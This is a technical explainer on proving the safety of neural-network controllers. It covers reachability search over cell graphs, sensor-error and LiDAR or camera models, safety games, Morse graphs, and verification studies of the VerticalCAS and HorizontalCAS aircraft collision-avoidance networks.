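*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) bounds how far a trained network's commands can differ from those of a controller that repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first command of each plan. The network responds quickly, whereas planning can take too long on a small onboard computer. Let ε be the largest difference between the two controllers' commands at any permitted state, and let Lᵤ bound how much the next state changes per unit change in the command. The network then behaves like the original controller with an extra disturbance of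 at most Lᵤε.

They design the planner to withstand this disturbance. Its commands stay at least ε inside the permitted limits, so the network's commands are also permitted. Its predicted states keep a safety margin that depends on how many steps *n* they lie ahead:

margin = Lᵤε (Lₓⁿ − 1)/(Lₓ − 1)

Here Lₓ is the Lipschitz constant of one step.

For the braking car, suppose ε is 0.5 m/s². The original controller may then command at most 7.5 m/s², and the network's command at full braking lies between 7 and 8 m/s². With brake error, the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more, and its worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 28.6 to 33.3 metres.

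The margin for predicted states can be far more conservative. With half-second steps, the car's Lₓ is 1.5, as before, and its Lᵤ is 0.5. For a command error of 0.5 m/s², the formula gives a margin of about 28 metres after ten steps, but that error can shift the gap by at most 6.25 metres in those five seconds. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the margins may grow with the planning horizon and, in extreme cases, leave the planner without any feasible plan.

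The proof also needs an ε that holds at every permitted state, so checking the network only at its training states isn't enough. Alsmeier and colleagues use limits on how quickly the outputs of both controllers can change, and require the training states to cover the permitted set densely. If every permitted state lies within a distance *r* of a training state, the error there can exceed the error at that training state by at most *r* times the sum of the two limits. The limit for the example network is 3. If the original controller has the same limit, keeping this extra error to 0.3 m/s² requires an *r* of at most 0.05. A regular grid over gaps of 0 to 100 m and speeds of 0 to 30 m/s would then need 300,000 training states, and each further state variable would multiply that number.

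This proves the error bound, provided the limits on the rates of change are correct. An earlier version checked the error on random samples and used a statistical inequality, so it established the bound only with a certain confidence. Alsmeier and colleagues tested their method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and have not yet applied it to a vehicle.

### Sensor error

So far, the controller has received the exact state. With sensor error, the state it receives may lie in a different cell from the true one. The analyst must therefore bound the network's output over every state the sensor might report, while still computing the motion from the true cell. If the distance sensor can be off by 2 m in either direction, it may report anything from 18 to 23 m when the true gap is 20 to 21 m. The range of commands then widens from 7–8 m/s² to 5–8 m/s².

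Adding the sensor error to the motion instead, by keeping the original commands and enlarging the successor box by two metres, can fail. Reissig and colleagues give a small example. A system with the states a, b, c and d must reach d, but its sensor cannot distinguish b from c. Command 1 leads from b to d, and command 0 leads from c to d. The controller issues 1 when the sensor reads b and 0 when it reads c. If the sensor reads b while the system is in c, the controller issues 1, and the system can stay in c.

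If the analysis treats the sensor error as part of the motion, the system may jump between b and c, but the controller always receives the system's true location. It then issues the right command, and the analysis concludes that the system always reaches d. In reality, the system can stay in c while the sensor reports b at every step, so the controller keeps issuing command 1 and the system never reaches d.

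The braking car has the same problem. If the analyst adds the error to the motion, they assume that a car whose sensor reads 23 m really is 23 m from the obstacle, so gentle braking may be harmless. The graph then never includes the dangerous case, in which the sensor reads 23 m but the true gap is 21 m.

Sensor error also removes part of the advantage of quantised controllers, because a tiny error near a cell boundary can put the reading in the neighbouring cell. The same true cell can then receive several commands. Reissig and colleagues point out that a design method cannot be robust to sensor error if it assumes that each state always produces the same reading.

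*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) correctly accounts for position errors of up to 5 per cent by expanding each cell by 5 per cent of the distance to its centre before bounding the network. With the expanded cells, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long to find the possible commands.

### LiDAR: an exact model of the scan

Some controllers read LiDAR scans or camera images instead of a few state variables. Dividing the space of all possible images into cells is impractical because even a 128-pixel image with two brightness levels per pixel has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The analyst therefore needs a model that bounds what the sensor can return from each position.

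*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) derives such a model from geometry. The robot moves in a flat workspace among known obstacles with straight edges, and its LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along laser beams at fixed angles. The paper divides the workspace into regions within which each beam hits the same edge wherever the robot stands. Within each region, the scan is therefore a linear function of position plus a constant, so it combines easily with a ReLU network.

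To find the regions, their algorithm traces a line backwards along each beam direction from every corner of the workspace and obstacles. These lines and the obstacle edges form the regions' boundaries. With 12 corners, a scanner with 8 beams produces 137 regions and one with 298 beams produces 142,487. Computing the larger set took 87 seconds.

The graph initially contains an edge between every pair of cells. A solver then removes an edge if it can prove that no state in one cell leads to the other. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so the solver proposes a combination of active and inactive ReLUs for the whole network and checks whether any robot position is consistent with it. A network with 32 neurons has about 4.3 billion combinations, but only 11 were possible in the region that Sun and colleagues tested. Finding the possible combinations in advance shortened later checks. For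 a network with 62 neurons in three layers, it cut the time for one edge check from more than an hour to 59 seconds.

The preparation itself is slow, especially for deep networks. For just one region, it took about three and a half hours for that 62-neuron network and two and a half hours for one with 702 neurons in a single layer. The number of edges is another obstacle, since even 137 regions form nearly 19,000 ordered pairs. To reduce the number of checks, Sun and colleagues first test groups of regions together and examine individual regions only if the solver cannot rule out the whole group.

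Their method proves that a robot starting in the computed safe set does not occupy an obstacle at any time step. The proof assumes that the robot's motion is linear, the scanner keeps a fixed heading and the measurements contain no noise. A shiny surface that deflects a beam would violate the last assumption.

### Cameras: a learned model of the image

A camera image depends on lighting, skid marks and faded paint as well as geometry. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore trained a second network to generate the images. They studied a simulated light aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, whose controller steers using pictures from a camera on the right wing. Preprocessing reduces each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

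The image generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers for other variation in the image, such as which part of a painted dash is visible. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator and then joined its output to the controller's input. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering command, so the usual bounding methods apply. Within each cell, the verifier covers all permitted values of the two extra inputs, so these inputs act like a bounded disturbance.

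The analysis divided distance and heading error into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells, and computed the lowest and highest steering command in every cell. The graph proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some states near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no room to turn back.

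The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. To check how well these represent the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest one the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. The measure helped them choose between two generators, one of which left out large parts of the centreline. But it cannot show that the generator covers every image a real camera might take. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

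### Measured error and confidence statements

An analyst can measure a sensor's errors instead of modelling the sensor. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, assume that a perception network estimates a few state variables and that a controller with a known formula acts on the estimates. They run many trajectories, record the estimation errors, and use conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, to bound the errors on new trajectories.

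Perception error often depends on where the vehicle is, so Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and give each one its own bound. For each region, they take the largest error from every recorded trajectory that passes through it and sort these values. With seven regions and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each bound may fail with a probability of 0.05/7, or about 0.7 per cent. If 1,500 trajectories pass through a region, its bound is the 1,491st smallest value. The failure probabilities add up to at most 5 per cent, so all the bounds hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence. A conventional worst-case reachability analysis then uses them as limits on the sensor error. Geng and colleagues propagate sets instead of building a graph, but an analyst could use the same regional bounds to enlarge each cell to include the states that the controller's perception may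 report from it.

The tests used the mountain car, with blurred images, and a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR. For the mountain car, the reachable sets had a total width of 4.36 with seven regions, compared with 5.51 for the best bounds that vary with time instead of position, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. For the racing car, the smallest reachable areas were nearly equal, at 2.456 square metres with regional bounds and 2.469 with time-based bounds. These regional bounds kept the car at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.82 for the time-based bounds.

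The reachability step is a proof, but the overall guarantee is probabilistic. A new trajectory stays inside the computed sets with a probability of at least 95 per cent, provided its starting state and sensor errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The racing car could therefore leave the sets in up to one in 20 five-second runs. It may still avoid the walls in those runs, but Geng and colleagues give no guarantee that it will.

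## Searching the graph for a route to a collision

Once the analyst has bounded the commands and drawn the edges, they only have to check whether any path in the finite graph leads from a cell where the vehicle may start to a cell where it may collide. Tripakis (2019) points out in *Verification, Reachability* that any algorithm that visits every node of a graph can do this automatically, although in practice the number of states often explodes.

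A toy version of the braking car is small enough to search by hand. Each cell combines a gap from 1 to 8 with a speed from 0 to 3, so there are 32 cells. The cell (7, 3) has a gap of 7 and a speed of 3. In one period the gap shrinks by the current speed. Coasting leaves the speed unchanged, while braking reduces it by 1 or 2, depending on the state of the brakes, but never below 0. A gap of zero or less is a collision.

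### Forward search

The forward algorithm starts where the vehicle starts:

1. Mark every cell that contains a possible starting state.
2. If a marked cell is unsafe, stop. The graph contains a route to a collision.
3. Follow every edge out of the marked cells and mark the cells at the other end.
4. If step 3 marked nothing new, stop. No route exists. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Every round except the last marks at least one new cell, so the search takes at most as many rounds as there are cells. A program that also records which cell led to each new one can print the route it finds.

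Suppose the toy car's controller brakes at gaps of 7 or less and coasts at a gap of 8. From (7, 3), braking leads to (4, 2) or (4, 1). The next round adds (2, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the one after that adds (1, 0). A stopped car stays where it is, so the search ends with seven marked cells and no collision. From (8, 3), the car coasts to (5, 3) and then brakes, which may lead to (2, 2) and, one period later, a gap of zero.

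### Why an empty search proves safety

Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the states of a real vehicle at successive controller updates. Induction over these updates proves that each state lies in a marked cell.

The search marked every cell that contains a state from the initial set. Assuming the vehicle starts in that set, x₀ lies in a marked cell.

**One step.** Suppose xₜ lies in a marked cell *c*.

- The controller issues a command *u*. If the bounds on the controller are sound and allow for sensor error, *u* is one of the commands for which the analyst drew edges from *c*.
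- If the motion model is right, the disturbance stays within its bound and the cells leave no gaps, the construction of the graph guarantees an edge from *c* to a cell that contains the next state xₜ₊₁.
- The search followed that edge and marked the cell.

Every later state therefore also lies in a marked cell. If the analyst has labelled every cell containing any unsafe state as unsafe, and no marked cell has that label, the vehicle does not collide at any update. Collisions between updates need a separate check.

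The graph of a safe vehicle may still contain a spurious path to a collision. For example, one edge may enter a cell near its left side and the next may leave from its right side, although no single trajectory does both.

### All future time, or only a horizon

When the forward search ends without finding a collision, no edge leads out of the marked set. The induction therefore holds for any number of steps, so the result covers all future time.

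Many tools keep less information in memory. They store only Rₜ, the cells the vehicle may occupy after exactly *t* periods, and replace it at each step. The algorithm in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* works this way and stops when Rₜ equals Rₜ₋₁. For the toy car starting at (7, 3), the sets are:

- R₁ = {(4, 2), (4, 1)}
- R₂ = {(2, 1), (2, 0), (3, 0)}
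- R₃ = {(1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0)}
- R₄ = R₃

Kresse and colleagues stop the search as soon as the new set is contained in the previous one; the two sets need not be equal. If Rₜ₊₁ ⊆ Rₜ, then every successor of a cell in Rₜ₊₁ is also a successor of a cell in Rₜ, so Rₜ₊₂ ⊆ Rₜ₊₁. The same argument applies to every later step. From step t on, the vehicle therefore stays within Rₜ, whose cells the search has already checked.

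The sets may also fail to settle. If two cells lead only to each other and the vehicle starts in one of them, Rₜ alternates between the two forever. *Guaranteeing Safety* recommends checking for such cycles, because an inductive argument for all future time needs either a fixed point or a cycle. A finite graph with unchanging edges has only finitely many sets of cells, so the sequence must eventually repeat, but this can take a very long time. Marking cells cumulatively avoids the problem, but the analyst no longer knows when the vehicle can be in each cell. This matters if a cell is dangerous only at certain times, such as when two aircraft are at the same altitude.

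Methods that propagate boxes instead of whole cells are not guaranteed to finish, since there are infinitely many possible boxes. Kresse and colleagues therefore limited the number of periods. For cruise control the limit was 200, and all their runs reached a fixed point before it. In a simulated docking task, it took more than 850 periods for every box to reach the goal region, where the analysis assumes the vehicle stays safe.

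If the limit comes first, the certificate has only a finite horizon, which can be of little use. For example, the toy car that started at (8, 3) is at (5, 3) after one period and has not collided, so a certificate with a horizon of one period would be correct, but with weak brakes the car will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does next. A longer horizon only postpones this problem, since 200 periods of a tenth of a second are just 20 seconds of driving. To make a finite result permanent, the analyst has to show that the last set lies inside a region where the same controller is already known to be safe for ever.

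### Searching backward from the collision

The same graph can be searched from the other end:

1. Mark every unsafe cell.
2. Mark every cell that has an edge into a marked cell.
3. If a marked cell contains a possible starting state, stop. A route exists. If step 2 marked nothing new, stop. No route exists. Otherwise, repeat step 2.

On a finished graph, the two searches give the same result about whether a route exists. But a backward search that continues past the first starting cell it reaches finds every starting cell with a route to a collision in a single run. With the toy controller, it first marks the six cells in which the speed is at least as large as the gap. It then adds (3, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 3), followed by (6, 3) and (8, 3). The car can safely start in any of the other 21 cells.

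The computation needed for a forward search depends on how many cells the vehicle can reach from the start, and for a backward search on how many cells can lead to a collision. A car that may start almost anywhere will reach most of the grid, but perhaps only a narrow band of cells leads to a crash, so the backward search needs less computation. For a car that always leaves from the same parking space, the forward search may need less. The difference matters most when the program computes edges only as it needs them. Bak and Tran's backward search of an aircraft problem took 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, while an earlier forward analysis of a similar system took 227 processor-hours, most of them spent on bounding the networks.

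Computing edges backward has its own difficulty, because the program must find the states from which the controller would have issued a given command, and many different inputs can produce the same network output. Partly for this reason, most research on systems controlled by neural networks computes forward, according to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026).

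Bak and Tran avoid inverting the network by using a quantised controller. They take one piece of the unsafe set and one command, and compute where the aircraft must have been one period earlier if it was following that command. Their motion model is linear and reversible under a fixed turn command, so they can compute this earlier set exactly. They then run the network once for each grid cell that touches the set and discard the cells where it gives a different command. If a remaining cell is a starting cell, they have found a route to a collision. Otherwise, they repeat this from the remaining cells. In theory, the recursion could continue forever without reaching a starting state, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

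Disturbances also give the word "predecessor" two possible meanings. Akinwande and colleagues define both, where next(y) is the set of possible successors of a state *y*:

may(X) = { y : next(y) ∩ X ≠ ∅ }

must(X) = { y : next(y) ⊆ X }

In the toy graph, a car that brakes at (3, 2) moves either to (1, 1), where a collision is unavoidable, or to (1, 0), where it has stopped. Braking there may therefore lead to a collision but doesn't have to. A search for collisions has to include every state that *may* lead to one, so any approximation has to overestimate that set of states. To prove that a vehicle reaches its goal, the analyst needs states that *must* lead there, so any approximation has to underestimate the set. Akinwande and colleagues developed algorithms for both and combined them with forward analysis.

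On a graph, combining forward and backward search can shorten both. The forward search checks the first *t* periods for collisions, and the backward search marks every cell from which a collision is possible within the remaining *T* − *t*. If the forward search finds no collision and no cell in *Rₜ* is marked, there is no collision within *T* periods.

### Letting the controller choose

Both searches so far test one given controller. An engineer may also want to know whether any controller could keep the vehicle safe starting from a particular state. When the command can be chosen freely, a backward search can again compute two different sets. One contains the states from which a controller can steer the vehicle into the target, and the other contains the states from which the vehicle cannot avoid it (*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*,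 2023). If the target is a collision, the second set is the losing set.

Finding the losing set on a graph amounts to solving a game. The controller picks a command, and an opponent, who stands for the disturbance and for the vehicle's unknown position within the cell, picks one of the edges for that command. Write succ(c, u) for the cells that the vehicle may enter from *c* under *u*, and let W₀ contain every cell that is not unsafe. Each round keeps a cell only if at least one command leads exclusively to cells that are still in the set:

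Wₖ₊₁ = { c ∈ Wₖ : succ(c, u) ⊆ Wₖ for some command u }

The game is over when a round removes nothing. The removed cells and the unsafe cells together form the losing set of the graph. For the toy car, which can brake or coast in every cell, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Cells removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 3) | The car hits the obstacle within one period under either command |
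| 2 | (3, 2), (4, 3), (5, 3) | Coasting leads to a cell from round 1, and so does weak braking |
| 3 | (6, 3) | Coasting leads to (3, 3), and weak braking to (3, 2) |
| 4 | None | |

The car loses at gaps of up to 1 at speed 1, up to 3 at speed 2 and up to 6 at speed 3. If the brakes always lowered the speed by 2, these limits would fall to 1, 2 and 4, and seven cells would be lost instead of ten.

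The cell (8, 3) is not in the losing set, although the controller described earlier may crash from there. Braking at (8, 3) would lead to (5, 2) or (5, 1), and the car can still stop from either. The possible crash from (8, 3) is therefore due to a flaw in the controller, whereas no controller can guarantee safety from (6, 3).

The commands that remain after the game form a safe strategy. At (7, 3) only braking remains, because coasting leads to (4, 3). At (6, 2) the car may brake or coast. Meyer and colleagues call such an assignment of commands to cells a safety controller. They note that a maximal one exists, which allows every command that any safety controller for the same graph allows. It exists because two safety controllers can be merged into another by permitting the commands of both in each cell. Every permitted command still leads only to cells from which at least one of the two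 can keep the car safe.

Kresse and colleagues play the game over a limited number of periods when they repair a controller. They look for a command that leaves a safe next command in every resulting box, and so on up to the chosen depth.

Spurious edges give the opponent extra moves, and a short list of commands may omit the one that would save the vehicle. Both errors can only enlarge the losing set. A vehicle outside the set can therefore stay safe if the assumptions hold, but a vehicle inside it will not necessarily collide.

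The maximal controlled invariant set, the counterpart of the losing set, contains every state from which a controller can satisfy all constraints forever. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) presents a method for computing inner and outer approximations of this set for systems in which a neural network corrects a simpler motion model. The method divides the continuous range of commands into finitely many subsets, so that testing one representative command from each is enough. This avoids having to choose a short list of commands. The inner approximation contains only states from which the vehicle can stay safe, and the outer approximation contains all such states.

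### From the graph back to the vehicle

A winning strategy on the graph assigns commands to cells, but the vehicle moves through a continuous space. Reissig and colleagues worked out when the strategy still wins there. They define a feedback refinement relation, which links each state of the vehicle to one or more cells. For every state *x* linked to a cell *c*, it must satisfy two conditions:

1. Every command that the graph allows at *c* is available to the vehicle at *x*.
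2. If such a command *u* can take the vehicle from *x* to x′, then the graph has an edge under *u* from *c* to every cell linked to x′.

In the braking car's graph, a state is linked to the cells that contain it, and the rule for drawing edges ensures that the second condition holds. The vehicle needs only a table of commands. In each period, it finds the cell its state lies in, looks up a command for that cell and carries it out.

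This works for the same reason as the earlier induction. Suppose the vehicle is in a winning cell and carries out one of that cell's surviving commands. All successors of the cell under that command are winning cells, and by the second condition they include every cell linked to the vehicle's new state. The vehicle will therefore find another safe command in whichever of these linked cells it looks up next.

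The word "every" in the second condition matters when cells overlap or share a boundary, because the vehicle may then look up any of several cells. Alternating simulation, an older and more common relation, requires only one matching cell and lets the vehicle use a different command from the one in the graph. Reissig and colleagues show how this can go wrong with two states that share a cell but, as in their sensor example, need different commands to move on. A controller that receives the exact state can always choose the right command, so alternating simulation allows a graph in which the system always leaves the cell. But if the controller receives only the cell, it can't distinguish the two states, and the system may never leave.

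With alternating simulation, the vehicle may also have to carry the whole graph and track its position in it, even if the strategy itself needs no memory. This is impractical for graphs with millions of cells and billions of edges. Under a feedback refinement relation, the vehicle needs only the table. Reissig and colleagues also prove a converse. If every controller designed on the graph can be transferred this way, with the vehicle never doing anything the graph doesn't allow, the relation must satisfy their two conditions.

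### Where the vehicle ends up

Even if the graph has no route to a collision, the car may never reach its destination. To study long-run behaviour, analysts look for strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of cells in which every cell has a path to every other. A group is recurrent if it contains at least one edge, so a single cell is recurrent only if it has an edge to itself. Any endless path through a finite graph eventually stays within one recurrent group. In the toy graph, the only recurrent groups are the eight cells with speed 0, so a car that never collides must eventually stop.

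Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, applied this idea to robot controllers, including learned ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into a uniform grid and simulate the controlled robot for a fixed time from every corner of every cell.
2. Draw edges from each cell to all cells within a distance of Ld/2 from the end point of any of its corners. Here *d* is the length of the cell's diagonal and *L* is a Lipschitz constant for the simulated motion. No state in the cell is farther than d/2 from the nearest corner, so its end point cannot be farther than Ld/2 from that corner's end point.
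3. Find the recurrent groups with Tarjan's algorithm, whose running time is proportional to the number of cells plus the number of edges. Then draw a smaller graph, the Morse graph, which has one node for each recurrent group and shows which groups lead to which others.
4. For each recurrent group with no path to another, collect the cells from which it is the only recurrent group within reach.

Vieira and colleagues prove that, if no edges are missing, every trajectory from the cells collected in step 4 eventually enters the group, so these cells belong to the group's region of attraction. An engineer can use this to check, for example, that a controller brings the robot to its goal from a wide range of starting states. The grids are large, but the Morse graphs in their examples had only tens of nodes.

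They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, a two-link robot called an acrobot and a car that cannot reverse. Some controllers came from reinforcement learning, and others were linear-quadratic regulators (LQR), a standard type of linear feedback controller. The Corke controller steers the car with simple linear rules based on its distance and angle to the goal. For comparison, they trained a neural network to estimate each region of attraction. The table shows how much of the true region each method found. They used long simulations from a fine grid of starting states as the ground truth.

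| Robot and controller | Neural network estimate | Morse graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 97.54% | 97.49% |
| Pendulum, learned | 30.18% | 98.5% |
| Acrobot, LQR | 89.06% | 96.36% |
| Acrobot, learned controller followed by LQR | 13.79% | 98.75% |
| Car, LQR | 7.55% | 0% |
| Car, Corke | 10.23% | 86.69% |
| Car, learned | 91.47% | 100% |

The Morse graph did best on the learned controllers. It also needed fewer simulation steps for the pendulum's learned controller, 6.6 million against 341.9 million. For the acrobot, which has four state variables to the pendulum's two, it needed 2.1 billion steps to analyze the combined controller, about four times as many as the neural network estimate.

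The result for the LQR car was 0 per cent because the grid cells were too coarse. The method merged 74 per cent of the state space into one recurrent group and could not draw a useful conclusion about that group. The competing methods reported a region of attraction for this car, but they wrongly included states from which it drives out of the permitted area. A coarse grid can also make a long trajectory look like an endless loop. When the learned car approaches its goal facing the wrong way, it drives in a circle to correct its heading. On a coarse grid, this appeared as a large ring of recurrent cells. On a finer grid, the ring shrank to a smaller group around the goal.

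The theorem requires a correct upper bound on *L*, but in practice Vieira and colleagues had only an estimate. If the estimate is too low, edges may be missing, and the regions are no longer proved. Their motion model also does not include disturbances. Even a correct region of attraction shows only where the robot ends up, so a separate search is needed to rule out collisions with obstacles on the way.

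For the Corke car, some trajectories leave the grid. Vieira and colleagues added a node for these and removed every cell from which the car could only leave the grid. They used the map of the remaining region to build a better controller. They chose an intermediate goal inside the region and designed a second Corke controller to reach it from the states the original could not handle. When the car enters the region, the original controller takes over. According to their Morse graph analysis, this combination brings the car to its goal from the entire state space.

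## What the method proved and disproved for aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have tested these searches most thoroughly on aircraft collision avoidance, where an encounter between two aircraft can be described by a few numbers and the controller chooses from a short list of commands. Two studies of closely related systems seem to disagree. The first, from 2019, proved that its networks keep aircraft apart, and the second, from 2022, found collisions in less than a minute. Both examined prototypes or research imitations, not equipment in service.

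### From rules to tables to networks

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. It projects both flight paths forward and applies hand-written rules. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the US aviation authority began to support a successor around 2010 because TCAS issued more and more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, and because nobody could easily predict how changing one rule would affect the rest.

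The successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a graph with actions in which every transition has a known probability. Near-collisions carry a large penalty, while alerts and changes of advice carry smaller ones. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision to calculate the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives climb and descend advisories. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns.

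The turn table's seven inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the intruder and the protected aircraft (the ownship), the previous advisory, and the time τ until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) counts nearly 90 million grid points for each of the five possible previous advisories. Even a version thinned by a factor of about 180 takes more than 2 gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026). A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

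Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the table. Together, the networks are smaller than the table by a factor of about 1,000. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

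The networks are least accurate where the table calls for a turn, which is where accuracy matters most. Boniol and colleagues found that five networks matched the table at only 57 to 70 per cent of these points, compared with 92 to 99 per cent of the points where it advises no manoeuvre. A turn other than the one in the table may also prevent a collision, so only a closed-loop analysis can show whether the errors are harmless.

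Such an analysis needs an unsafe set, and researchers use near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet (30 metres) of each other vertically and 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally. This definition lets researchers treat aircraft as points. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision.

### VerticalCAS: climbing and descending

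Parts of ACAS X were not public in 2019, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source imitations for *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. VerticalCAS, modeled on ACAS Xa, issues climb and descend advisories, and HorizontalCAS, modeled on ACAS Xu, issues turn advisories.

VerticalCAS chooses one of nine advisories every second. Its table covers 36.4 million states and takes up 1.22 gigabytes. The nine networks that replace the table, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, take up 103 kilobytes and give the same advisory 94.9 per cent of the time. To simplify the networks, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the intruder flies level. This left three inputs: the intruder's altitude *h* relative to the ownship, the ownship's vertical speed *v*, and τ, which here is the time until horizontal separation is lost.

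The analysis divided *h* into 380 intervals, *v* into 43 and τ into 40, which gives 653,600 cells. The cells are smallest where the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. The verifier ReluVal then used 52.5 million queries and 5.54 processor-hours to determine which advisories each network can issue in each cell.

If the ownship accelerates vertically at *a* for one second, the state changes as follows:

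h′ = h − v − ½a

v′ = v + a

The proof needs limits on the acceleration *a*. Julian and Kochenderfer assumed 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb and 13.4 ft/s² for a strengthened one, with the same values downwards for descents. The pilot may deviate from these values by up to δ in either direction. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the acceleration may be up to 3 + δ upwards or downwards.

An extra equation also excluded some of the unreachable states that boxes include. Adding twice the equation for h′ to the equation for v′ cancels the acceleration and leaves 2h′ + v′ = 2h − v. Suppose the intruder is 300 to 310 feet above, the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s, and the pilot starts a descent with δ = 5. A second later, the box contains altitude differences h′ from 301.6 to 318.6 feet and vertical speeds v′ from −17.2 to −5.2 ft/s. The extra equation limits 2h′ + v′ to between 598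 and 620. This rules out the corner with the largest separation and the slowest descent, where the sum is 632, since an aircraft can only gain that much separation by descending faster.

The search begins with every cell at τ = 40 seconds. At each step it adds the cells at the top and bottom of the grid, because an intruder may arrive from above or below with less time remaining. It also continues past τ = 0, because the intruder might stay alongside at the same speed. For δ = 0, the search reached a fixed point 29 seconds after τ = 0 without finding a near mid-air collision.

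Julian and Kochenderfer then increased δ until the proof failed:

| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Smallest separation at the fixed point (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | Yes |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | Yes |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | – | No |

At δ = 5, the proof succeeds with a margin of one foot. Because the search over-approximates the motion, the real separation may be larger than the computed one, and the system may still be safe at δ = 6, where the proof fails.

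With a tolerance of 5 ft/s², the proof covers accelerations of 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s² in ordinary climbs, which includes the full range of 8.33 to 16.2 ft/s² that the table's designers assumed. For the clear-of-conflict advisory, however, the table's model lets the pilot accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, while the proof allows only 8 ft/s², so the certificate excludes some behaviour that the table was meant to handle. The table's model could give unlikely accelerations little weight, but a worst-case proof cannot.

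Pilots also need time to react, so Julian and Kochenderfer modeled a delay of up to three seconds by letting the ownship follow any of the last three advisories. The search then had to track the recent sequence of advisories as well as the cell. With this delay, near mid-air collisions became reachable even with δ = 0. Suppose the intruder is just above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the ownship passes above the intruder, the system may advise a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. Such reversals can repeat and keep the two aircraft close together. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against more than one reversal, the search found no near mid-air collisions.

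### HorizontalCAS: turning

HorizontalCAS has the same five advisories as ACAS Xu. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, the ownship at 200 ft/s (about 220 km/h) and the intruder at 185 ft/s. Forty networks replace the table, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and τ (eight values), and they agree with it 97.9 per cent of the time.

Turning makes the motion harder to enclose. The boxes become very loose if the state consists of distance and bearing, so Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to take the intruder's *x* and *y* positions instead. With relative heading divided into 360 one-degree intervals, there were 74.1 million cells. ReluVal needed 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours to find the possible advisories.

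When turn rates were exact and the intruder flew straight, the search reached a fixed point 115 seconds after τ = 0. The aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart, more than twice the required distance. But even a small turn-rate error made a near mid-air collision reachable in the graph.

Julian and Kochenderfer then reduced the penalty for alerts in the decision process, recomputed the table and trained new networks. The new system alerts earlier and more often, and they proved it safe for errors of up to 0.2 degrees per second in each aircraft's turn rate. An intruder turning steadily at that rate changes its heading by 16 degrees in 80 seconds. The model used to compute the table included intruder turns five times as fast.

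Two further attempts failed:

- **An equally fast intruder.** When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the surplus states let the intruder creep closer in the graph than it could in reality, until it reached the ownship. If an intruder really can manoeuvre as well as the ownship, it may chase the ownship into a collision, and the method cannot guarantee safety.
- **Sensor error.** With position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory. The graph therefore contained paths on which the system keeps reversing its advice until the aircraft meet. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily.

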